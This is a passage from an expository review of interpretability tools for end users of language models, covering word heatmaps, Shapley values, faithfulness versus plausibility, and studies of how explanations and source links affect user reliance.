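# Interpretability tools for end users of language models: what they show, whether they improve trust, and why they are scarce

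## What a decision trace is and how user trust is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most people who use them are end users, who work with the answers but have no training in machine learning and no access to the program's code or its weights (the billions of numbers adjusted when the model is trained). End users see the question and the answer, but almost nothing of how the model produced the answer.

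Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Researchers build most interpretability tools for one another, but some produce results a layperson could read, such as coloured words in a prompt or a panel beside the chat window. A decision trace is any display presented as showing which causes, inside or outside the model, led to a particular output. A trace can be wrong and still change what people think of a model and what they do with its answers. Evaluating one therefore requires evidence about the model and separate evidence about the people who see it.

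### How a language model produces an answer

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an attention step first mixes in information from elsewhere in the text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the result for each token as a weighted sum over the tokens in the sequence, with weights that the model recalculates for every text. A feed-forward step then processes each position on its own. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position are called activations.

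The arithmetic that ties the layers together is short. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, each layer adds two updates to a running list of numbers, h:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model converts h into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 92% and "Sydney" 4%, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software draws one token at random from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. A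 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

### Why there is no stored reason to display

For some programs, the reason for an output exists in a form that can be printed. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) compares a clinic's linear model with a chatbot that the clinic adds later. A linear model multiplies each of a few factors, such as age and blood pressure, by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the list of products is the reason for the score. The paper argues that users can explain such a score because the factors match the categories the clinic already works with, and because they can change one factor and anticipate how the score will change. It argues that people often lack any such reliable way to explain long chatbot answers.

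A language model also computes a sum, but it is of little use to a reader. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final state as the token's starting list of numbers plus the output of every attention and feed-forward step. For a model with 60 layers, that makes 121 terms for a single token, each a long list of unlabeled numbers. Anyone who can run the model's code and weights can record every term exactly, but nobody can read off a short set of terms that corresponds to what a person would call a reason. Any display has to select from this record, group it or translate it, and each of these loses some information.

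The model also doesn't look up its answers in a file of facts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, includes quiz items on this sort of misconception. The correct answer to one item is that the model generated its output from patterns in its training, and that the output matched a true fact without any lookup. One wrong answer is that the model found the closest stored question and returned its saved answer. Chatbots with web search are a partial exception, since the system fetches documents and can list them. But Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that nothing guarantees that a model uses the documents it receives.

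Asking the model why it gave an answer does not get around the problem, because its reply is more text generated token by token, like the first answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the supporting detail in a chatbot's response describes why the answer is correct, but not necessarily why the model gave it.

### What users want to know

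An explanation answers a question, usually a why-question, and people have different questions about the same output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes a bank of more than 50 user questions about AI systems, drawn from interviews with 20 designers and covering 16 applications. Some of its nine categories concern a single output (why this, why not that, what if the input were different), and others concern the system's performance, its training data or what one can do with its output. Several categories don't concern the model's internals. The evidence is second-hand, though, because the interviews drew on practitioners' experience of what users need (*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, 2023).

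For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the questions come down to roughly five.

| The user's question | Displays that address it | What they draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | Written explanations, source links, colour coding for uncertain passages | Arguments for the answer, outside documents, an estimate of the model's confidence |
| Where did it come from? | Source links, tracing to training data | Documents the system fetched, or matching text in the training set |
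| What in my prompt mattered? | Heatmaps of influential words | An estimate of each word's effect on the output |
| What happened inside the model? | Reasoning traces, attribution graphs | Text the model writes before its final answer, or estimated causal links between features (directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) |
| How will it behave next? | Dashboards of the model's internal state | Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as the user's assumed age from activations |

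The matches are loose, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. If a system looks for a source after writing a sentence, the link can help a reader check the sentence, but it doesn't show where the sentence came from. Colour coding may warn that a date is doubtful without identifying any cause.

It is also unclear how often ordinary users ask about causes. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analyses the risks that chatbot users report. Opaque processes and outputs account for 1.23% of the reported risks, and users often needed an explanation only in high-stakes use, when they had to verify something. This low share is weak evidence about need, because people are unlikely to complain about lacking a display they have never seen, but it does suggest that most users care first about whether an answer is true.

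### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier research had often conflated. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may give legal weight to a reason that played no part in the prediction.

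*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example from a language model. The prompt asks whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with option A for implausible and option B for plausible. The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are a common feature of football. When the experimenters swap the two options, the model picks B again, which now means implausible, and explains that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options, the only thing that changed.

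Readers cannot detect this sort of failure by reading an explanation carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests. They delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes, or they alter something the explanation leaves out, as with Silva. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

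Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility across a set of models, though the sample was small and another language model, GPT-4o, scored the plausibility.

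A display can help people while being unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the first kind more convincing, accept more of the right answers and do better at their task. But the heatmap would misrepresent what influenced the model in every case. So if users improve in an experiment, that is evidence that the display is useful, but its faithfulness has to be tested separately.

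### Trust and reliance

Measures of users are similarly split, between trust and reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, mainly whether a person accepts the system's answer. It is appropriate when the person accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

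People can rely on a system they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students cited hallucinations (confident false statements), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI, but still relied on it heavily. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may also trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

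*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) found that scores on a 12-item trust questionnaire and a three-item short form both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and that the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But whether a higher score is an improvement depends on how reliable the model is. If a display reveals that a model guesses at medical doses, users should trust it less on doses. Under an evaluation that counts rising trust as success, that display would fail, while one that raised trust equally in good and bad answers would pass.

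### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user decides whether to accept each answer without seeing an explanation, then does the same with explanations on an equivalent set of questions. Whenever the user rejects an answer, they give their own, which is right half the time.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
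| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 21 |
| All answers accepted | 71 | 84 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 70.5% | 71% |

Without the explanation, the user rejects 29 answers and gets 14.5 of those questions right on average, which together with the 56 makes 70.5. With it, they reject 16, get 8 of those right, and end at 71. The user accepts 13 more answers but gains only half a point. Each extra right answer they accept adds half a point, because they would have got that question right half the time anyway, and each extra wrong one loses half a point. The seven extra right answers therefore add 3.5 points, and the six extra wrong ones take away 3.

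The user has also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before the explanation, they accepted 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. Afterwards they accepted 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 70, and someone who sorted the answers perfectly would score 85, so the explanation provides almost none of the possible benefit.

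The small gain depends on the user being a poor judge of the subject. If q is the chance that their own answer is right, the explanation changes accuracy by 7(1 − q) − 6q percentage points, or 7 − 13q, which is negative when q is above about 54%. For a user who is right 80% of the time on their own, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy from 79.2% to 75.8%.

A recent experiment found much the same pattern with real participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. In one comparison, participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns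 against interpreting the overall gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When advice is right more often than wrong, following more of it indiscriminately also raises the overall rate.

### What the usual measures miss

Acceptance is the simplest thing to record, but a total that combines right and wrong answers is close to useless for judging a display. In the example, that total would rise from 71 to 84. Splitting it by correctness is much better because it shows overreliance and underreliance, but a user who accepts a right answer may have known it already. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 studies address this by asking participants for their own answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite incorrect advice. This makes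 the studies somewhat less realistic, since few people write down a guess before they open a chatbot.

Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies used, measures what most users presumably care about. But it can hide large shifts in behaviour that cancel out, as the example shows, and it counts an error about a film's release date the same as an error about a drug. It also needs a baseline, because a user who improves with an explanation may only be copying the model more often. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than the stronger of the two does alone.

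Self-reported trust is easy to collect and gives some indication of whether people will keep using a product. It doesn't show whether their trust fits the model's record or affects what they do with a particular answer.

A fourth approach tests whether people can predict the model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a model's answer to one question and guess whether it will say yes or no to a related one, first without an explanation and then with it. The first round provides a baseline, because many follow-up answers are easy to predict from the earlier answer alone. This approach comes closest to testing whether a person has understood something about the model. But a person can correctly predict a model's answer without learning whether that answer is true. Good predictions also don't prove that an explanation is faithful,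 since it may match what the model tends to answer without describing how the model reaches its answers.

All of these measures are limited by the experiments that use them. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, which suits a question about end users. But about half acknowledged that their participants lacked relevant expertise or had no real stake in the task, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

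## Heatmaps of influential words

A word heatmap colours the words in a prompt by how strongly each one influenced the output. If a model classifies a restaurant review as negative, "bland" might appear in dark red and "table" in no colour. People can read a heatmap at a glance, but they cannot tell from the colours how the software computed them, and different methods measure different things.

### Attention, gradients and removal

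The easiest source of colours is attention, because the model already computes attention weights when it mixes information between positions in the text. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a question-answering model that reads "John travelled to the garden" and puts its greatest weight on "garden". A reader who concludes that "garden" was crucial to the answer is assuming that a high weight means high importance. The paper also points out that attention operates in several layers and that its input need not be the original text. By the second layer, the numbers at the position of "garden" already include information from "John" and "travelled", so a high weight there could reflect any of the three words. A large model also runs many attention steps in parallel in each layer, each with its own weights, so whoever draws the map has to choose one set or average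 them.

Gradients measure sensitivity. A gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when one input number changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, a small increase in x₁ raises the score six times as much as the same increase in x₂. For text, the software computes a gradient for every number in a token's starting list and condenses them into one value per token. But a language model isn't linear, so the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. A user presumably wants to know what would have happened without the word. If the word "bland" has already made a model 99.9% certain, a slight change to it may hardly affect the output, so the word can get a pale colour even though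 it determined the result.

Removal methods test this more directly by deleting words, running the model again and comparing the outputs. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME and KernelSHAP as the most widely used examples, because they work on any model. Anyone who can send prompts to a commercial chatbot can delete words from those prompts, whereas attention and gradients require access to the model's internals.

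LIME makes many copies of the prompt with random words removed and records the model's output for each. It then approximates the output as a sum of weights, one for each word present, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. These weights determine the colour of each word in the heatmap. SHAP also assigns each word a number, but bases it on Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players.

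### A worked Shapley example

The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of the other words (including the empty set), and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in S are present. The second bracket is the change in score when word i joins the words in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those words come before i. The formula therefore imagines someone adding the words back one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each word makes.

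A made-up sentiment model scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives 0.8 for "good", −0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "not good" and 0 when neither word is present. The two words can be added in only two orders.

| Order in which the words are added | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| "not", then "good" | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.15 | −0.75 |

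The two values add up to −0.6, the difference between the score for the full text and the score for an empty text. Shapley values always have this property, which is one reason researchers like them.

On its own, "good" raises the score by 0.8, but when "not" is already there, it lowers the score by 0.5. The heatmap would average these to 0.15, which describes neither case, and show "good" in a faint positive colour and "not" in a strong negative one. A reader would probably conclude that "good" pushed the score up a little and "not" pushed it down a lot. However, "not" hardly matters on its own. The result comes from "not" reversing the meaning of "good", which the heatmap can't show.

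The size of this joint effect is −0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −1.3, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each word. A method that deletes one word at a time from the full phrase gives different results. Deleting "good" changes the score from −0.6 to −0.1, so "good" gets −0.5. Deleting "not" changes it from −0.6 to 0.8, so "not" gets −1.4. Both calculations are correct, but "good" is faintly positive in the first and clearly negative in the second, even though the model and text are the same.

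Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Two words require four runs of the model, one for each combination, while 20 words require more than a million. KernelSHAP tests only a sample of the combinations and estimates the values with a weighted linear fit, so in practice the colours are estimates.

### The dispute over attention

Attention maps became popular before anyone had shown that they explain outputs. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on a range of language tasks and found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different sets of weights could produce equivalent predictions. If most of the weight can move from "bland" to "table" without affecting the prediction, it is hard to argue that the weight on "bland" explained it.

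Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on how one defines explanation, and that a proper test must consider all parts of the model. They proposed four tests. The first compares the model with a version that gives every word equal weight. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The third freezes the weights from a trained model and uses them in a separate diagnostic, and the fourth trains a whole model to produce misleading attention. They found misleading weights that left predictions intact, but those weights performed poorly on the diagnostic. They concluded that the earlier results don't prove that attention is useless for explanation.

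These findings are more compatible than the titles suggest, because attention weights can contain real information about a model without ranking the words by importance. However, a person looking at a heatmap is likely to take it for a ranking. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that researchers who want to assign importance to input words faithfully shift their effort from attention to methods designed for that purpose.

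In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested with human participants whether attention maps work as explanations that increase trust and reliance. They considered only tasks where attention correlated well with measured importance, and still concluded that the maps do not work for this purpose. The result suggests that agreement between two technical measures does not guarantee an effect on people.

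*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. Part of the difficulty is that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, so their results don't transfer directly to current chatbots with many layers of attention. The recent tools for chatbot answers described later avoid the issue by using removal. An attention map may suggest to a user which words to examine, but it seems that only a further test, such as deleting them, can show whether they mattered.

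### Maps that survive a scrambled model

Gradient methods are also disputed, mostly in work on image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed replacing a model's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers, either all at once or one layer at a time, and comparing the new heatmap with the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned. A companion test, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), compares the model's maps with those of a second model trained on the same data with shuffled labels. According to that review, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, although both methods had scored well on other measures.

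The equivalent for text would be a heatmap that looks sensible to a user but colours "terrible" in every review, whether or not the model uses the word.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that, on images, all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map has to highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test. The original results are therefore no longer conclusive about particular methods. The tests remain useful as a minimum requirement, but passing them rules out only one type of failure, because the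 correct map is usually unknown.

### Highlights and joint decisions

Even a faithful heatmap has to help people decide when to accept an answer. In early experiments, people who saw explanations often did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone could do better still. In one earlier study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

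Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words in the review tasks and written justifications in the logic task.

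People working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone in every condition. But explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They often increased accuracy when the AI was right and decreased it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot with beer reviews helps to explain why. Three groups of 50 crowd workers saw the AI's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, one also saw highlights for the predicted sentiment, and one saw highlights for both sentiments in different colours. Highlighting only the predicted sentiment made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, since someone could stop after a positive first sentence and miss the complaint at the end of the review. Highlighting both sentiments weakened this effect, presumably because readers then considered the alternative. Bansal and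 colleagues then tried highlighting both only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve final accuracy over the other explanations either.

Unfaithful highlights probably don't explain the pilot's result. The pilot used a simple linear classifier and took the highlights directly from its learned weights, which makes them about as faithful as a heatmap can be. Some participants still found the highlights confusing when they didn't seem to match the classifier's behaviour.

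### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely make the effort to analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something also makes people examine them.

Their experiment divided 199 online workers into six groups. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three groups each faced an obstacle designed to make them think. One group had to click a button to see the suggestion, another had to make their own choice before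 seeing it, and the third had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

The obstacles significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two ordinary explanation designs, but did not eliminate it. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

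The evidence for heatmaps is indirect, because the AI was simulated and the explanations listed recognised ingredients, estimated carbohydrate savings and similarity of flavour rather than highlighting words. But the proposed cause, people's reluctance to check, is not specific to ingredients and could apply equally to heatmaps.

### A dashboard and a conversation

Another idea is to let users ask for the explanation they want. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 participants and ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. Participants first decided alone, then could change their minds after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group got only the advice. The other groups could also explore five types of explanation, including SHAP, through a dashboard with tabs, a scripted chat or a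 chat run by a language model.

| Average per participant | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

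Users of both the dashboard and the chats over-relied on the AI. The drop in the third row is statistically significant for every group with explanations, and the language-model chat did significantly worse than the dashboard. The gains in the second row are much less certain, because only the scripted chat differed significantly from the control group. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by copying the AI. A further version steered the scripted chat towards the facts participants had relied on in their own decisions, but it did not solve the problem of over-reliance.

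Each interface combined SHAP with four other methods, so the experiment cannot isolate SHAP's effect. It still gives some reason to doubt that a more natural way of exploring explanations will make people more critical, because users of the language-model chat, the most flexible version, were the least likely to defend a correct answer.

### Why long answers are harder

In these experiments, the AI mostly chose from a short list of labels, such as positive or negative, so the software could measure how each word affected one score. A chatbot's answer has no single score, because each of its tokens is a separate prediction that could have its own heatmap. A prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 400 would produce 80,000 values, not counting the influence of earlier parts of the answer on later ones. Averaging the heatmaps would mix those for tokens that contain the substance with those for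 words like "however" and "the".

Someone therefore has to decide which part of the answer to explain. In LLM Analyzer, a tool built by Cheng and colleagues, the user does this by defining a yes-or-no test for the answer. In their main example, GPT-3.5 chooses a treatment for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning when she urinates, and the test is whether its answer contains "nitrofurantoin". The tool removes pieces of the patient's description, requests five answers to each altered prompt and records the proportion that pass. KernelSHAP then converts these proportions into a colour for each piece.

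Removing single words would often leave ungrammatical text, and a model's response to broken sentences may reveal little about its response to normal ones. LLM Analyzer therefore groups words by grammar, so that a phrase such as "in the neck" is kept or removed as a unit. In a check on 5,000 sentences, 97.2% of the shortened versions contained no new grammatical errors. Users can also replace phrases. In the example, changing 22 weeks to 38, a stage at which the drug is unsuitable, usually, but not always, stops GPT-3.5 from recommending it. A heatmap of the original prompt alone would not have shown this.

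*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose how the text is divided into pieces for colouring. In its example, a model advises against a restaurant for a customer who dislikes raw meat. Colouring whole sentences gives only a rough idea of the reason. When the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", the map shows that the model responded to the restaurant serving nothing but steak tartare. CafGa also plots how quickly the model's answer changes as it deletes the highest-ranked pieces, which gives some evidence of faithfulness. In this example, the faithfulness score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

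Grouping words also saves computation. CafGa requests ten answers for every altered prompt, and its standard sampling procedure uses up to 2n + 2,048 prompts for n pieces, so treating 100 words separately could require 22,480 answers to explain a single answer. In interactive use, the tool limits the number of samples to keep waits short, which presumably makes the estimates rougher.

Neither tool fully solves the problem of choosing what to explain. It is easy to test whether an answer contains a particular drug name but hard to test whether an essay is persuasive. Both tools have rules that check whether an answer implies a given statement, and LLM Analyzer uses a language model to judge this, which adds another possible source of error. Cheng and colleagues describe open-ended text as an unsolved research challenge.

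The evidence about ordinary users is also thin. Eight people aged 23 to 32 tested LLM Analyzer, and seven already knew explainable AI methods. Even so, two participants had difficulty interpreting the SHAP values. Six researchers gave their opinions in separate interviews. Ten people tested CafGa. The four novices among them rated it 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.0 from those with machine-learning experience, but they gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the model, slightly more than the experienced group's 5.8. In a second stage, four experts preferred the human-made explanations to two automatic alternatives in 64% of comparisons. Neither study tested whether participants' understanding was correct.

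### Perceived and tested understanding

A language model could explain these charts to people who struggle to read them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, participants rated how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and trusted its prediction. With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

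Only one of the seven was a word heatmap. It coloured words in a short biography from which a model predicted the person's job. It showed the smallest gain in perceived understanding, 0.19 points, and its gain in trust, 0.14, was not statistically significant. Participants rated their understanding of this chart highest overall, which left less room for improvement. People apparently already find coloured words clear, whether or not they interpret them correctly.

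The wording of the explanations may account for some of the increase in trust. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end each explanation with how the chart helps real users and to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. One of the largest gains in trust was for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, where participants read that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gave them a reason to trust the system that had little to do with understanding the chart. The sample was also unusual because 59.4% of participants reported using explainable AI tools at least weekly.

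More importantly, participants did not have to answer a question about the model, find an error or decide whether to accept a prediction. Truss and colleagues found that the rise in trust accompanied a rise in perceived understanding, which they acknowledge could reflect either real comprehension or an illusion of it.

He and colleagues measured understanding both by self-report and by a more objective test. According to their abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in what participants believed they understood. For the more objective test, they compared the three facts that each participant named as most important with the SHAP ranking. Users of the language-model chat matched the ranking significantly less well than the other groups with explanations, although they spent the longest on the study, an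 average of 62 minutes against 34 for the dashboard. They did not rate their explanations as significantly less clear or useful. The test is imperfect because participants named the facts behind their own decisions, and someone could understand the AI's priorities but disagree with them.

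## Explanations and source links in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually justify their answers to factual questions in a few sentences, and some answers also include links to web pages. Because these explanations and links are part of the answer, users see them far more often than heatmaps.

A model can also justify a wrong answer, because the justification is more generated text. To prepare an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 questions was right, and then to do the same for the incorrect answer. ChatGPT produced a justification every time, and only three of the 12 for incorrect answers contained a contradiction. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 argue both for and against the same claims. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the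 planet has more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5 cited Neptune's 14 known moons as evidence against this claim, although they support it.

Many people assume that a chatbot's justification describes how the model reached its answer. In an interview study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it produced them. Some got this impression from a step-by-step layout and others from links. One participant reasoned that a citation implies the information came from that source.

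### Reliance on right and wrong answers

In that study, each participant thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions, which covered general knowledge, health or law, and mathematics. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 second attempts, although their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Links seemed more useful than prompts. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. For example, one participant discovered from the sources that ChatGPT had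 assumed the wrong board size in a question about grains of rice that double on each square of a Go board. These numbers are too small to establish an effect, and Kim and colleagues used the study mainly to decide what to test next.

Their main experiment had 308 US participants and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply to each question from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The eight replies covered every combination of a right or wrong answer, an explanation or none, and three links or none, so Theta was right half the time, which participants did not know. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

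| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed incorrect answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence after a correct answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence after an incorrect answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Without links, an explanation multiplied the odds that a participant would follow a correct answer by about 1.8 (e^0.60 in the regression). Links without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with incorrect ones by 10. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, but the rise for correct answers alone is not.

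The questions were unusual, as the first column shows. With no explanation or links, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Averaged over right and wrong replies, their accuracy was 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links and 51.5% with both. Links alone did best, but by only 1.1 percentage points, and guessing at random would have given 50%.

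The best display also depends on how often the chatbot is right. When it was right, users were 6.5 points more accurate with links plus an explanation than with links alone. When it was wrong, they were 8.7 points less accurate. If people behaved the same way with a better chatbot, adding explanations would lead to more correct decisions whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time (8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7) = 0.57). Many chatbots probably exceed that on ordinary questions. A company could therefore improve its users' average accuracy by adding explanations, but users would be more likely to accept the chatbot's remaining errors.

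Contradictions within an explanation partly offset this effect. One wrong reply said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose naturally in only three replies, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

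Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in 25.8% of the cases that offered any. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which would exaggerate the benefit of clicking. Even those who clicked got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages tended to be accurate.

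### Explanations and source passages

Instead of requiring users to click a link, an interface can show them the source text directly. Si and colleagues tested this with 80 crowd workers, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. The study had five groups of 16 workers. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, which software had retrieved to imitate a search engine. The third read a GPT-3.5 explanation that included a verdict, the fourth read arguments for both sides, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

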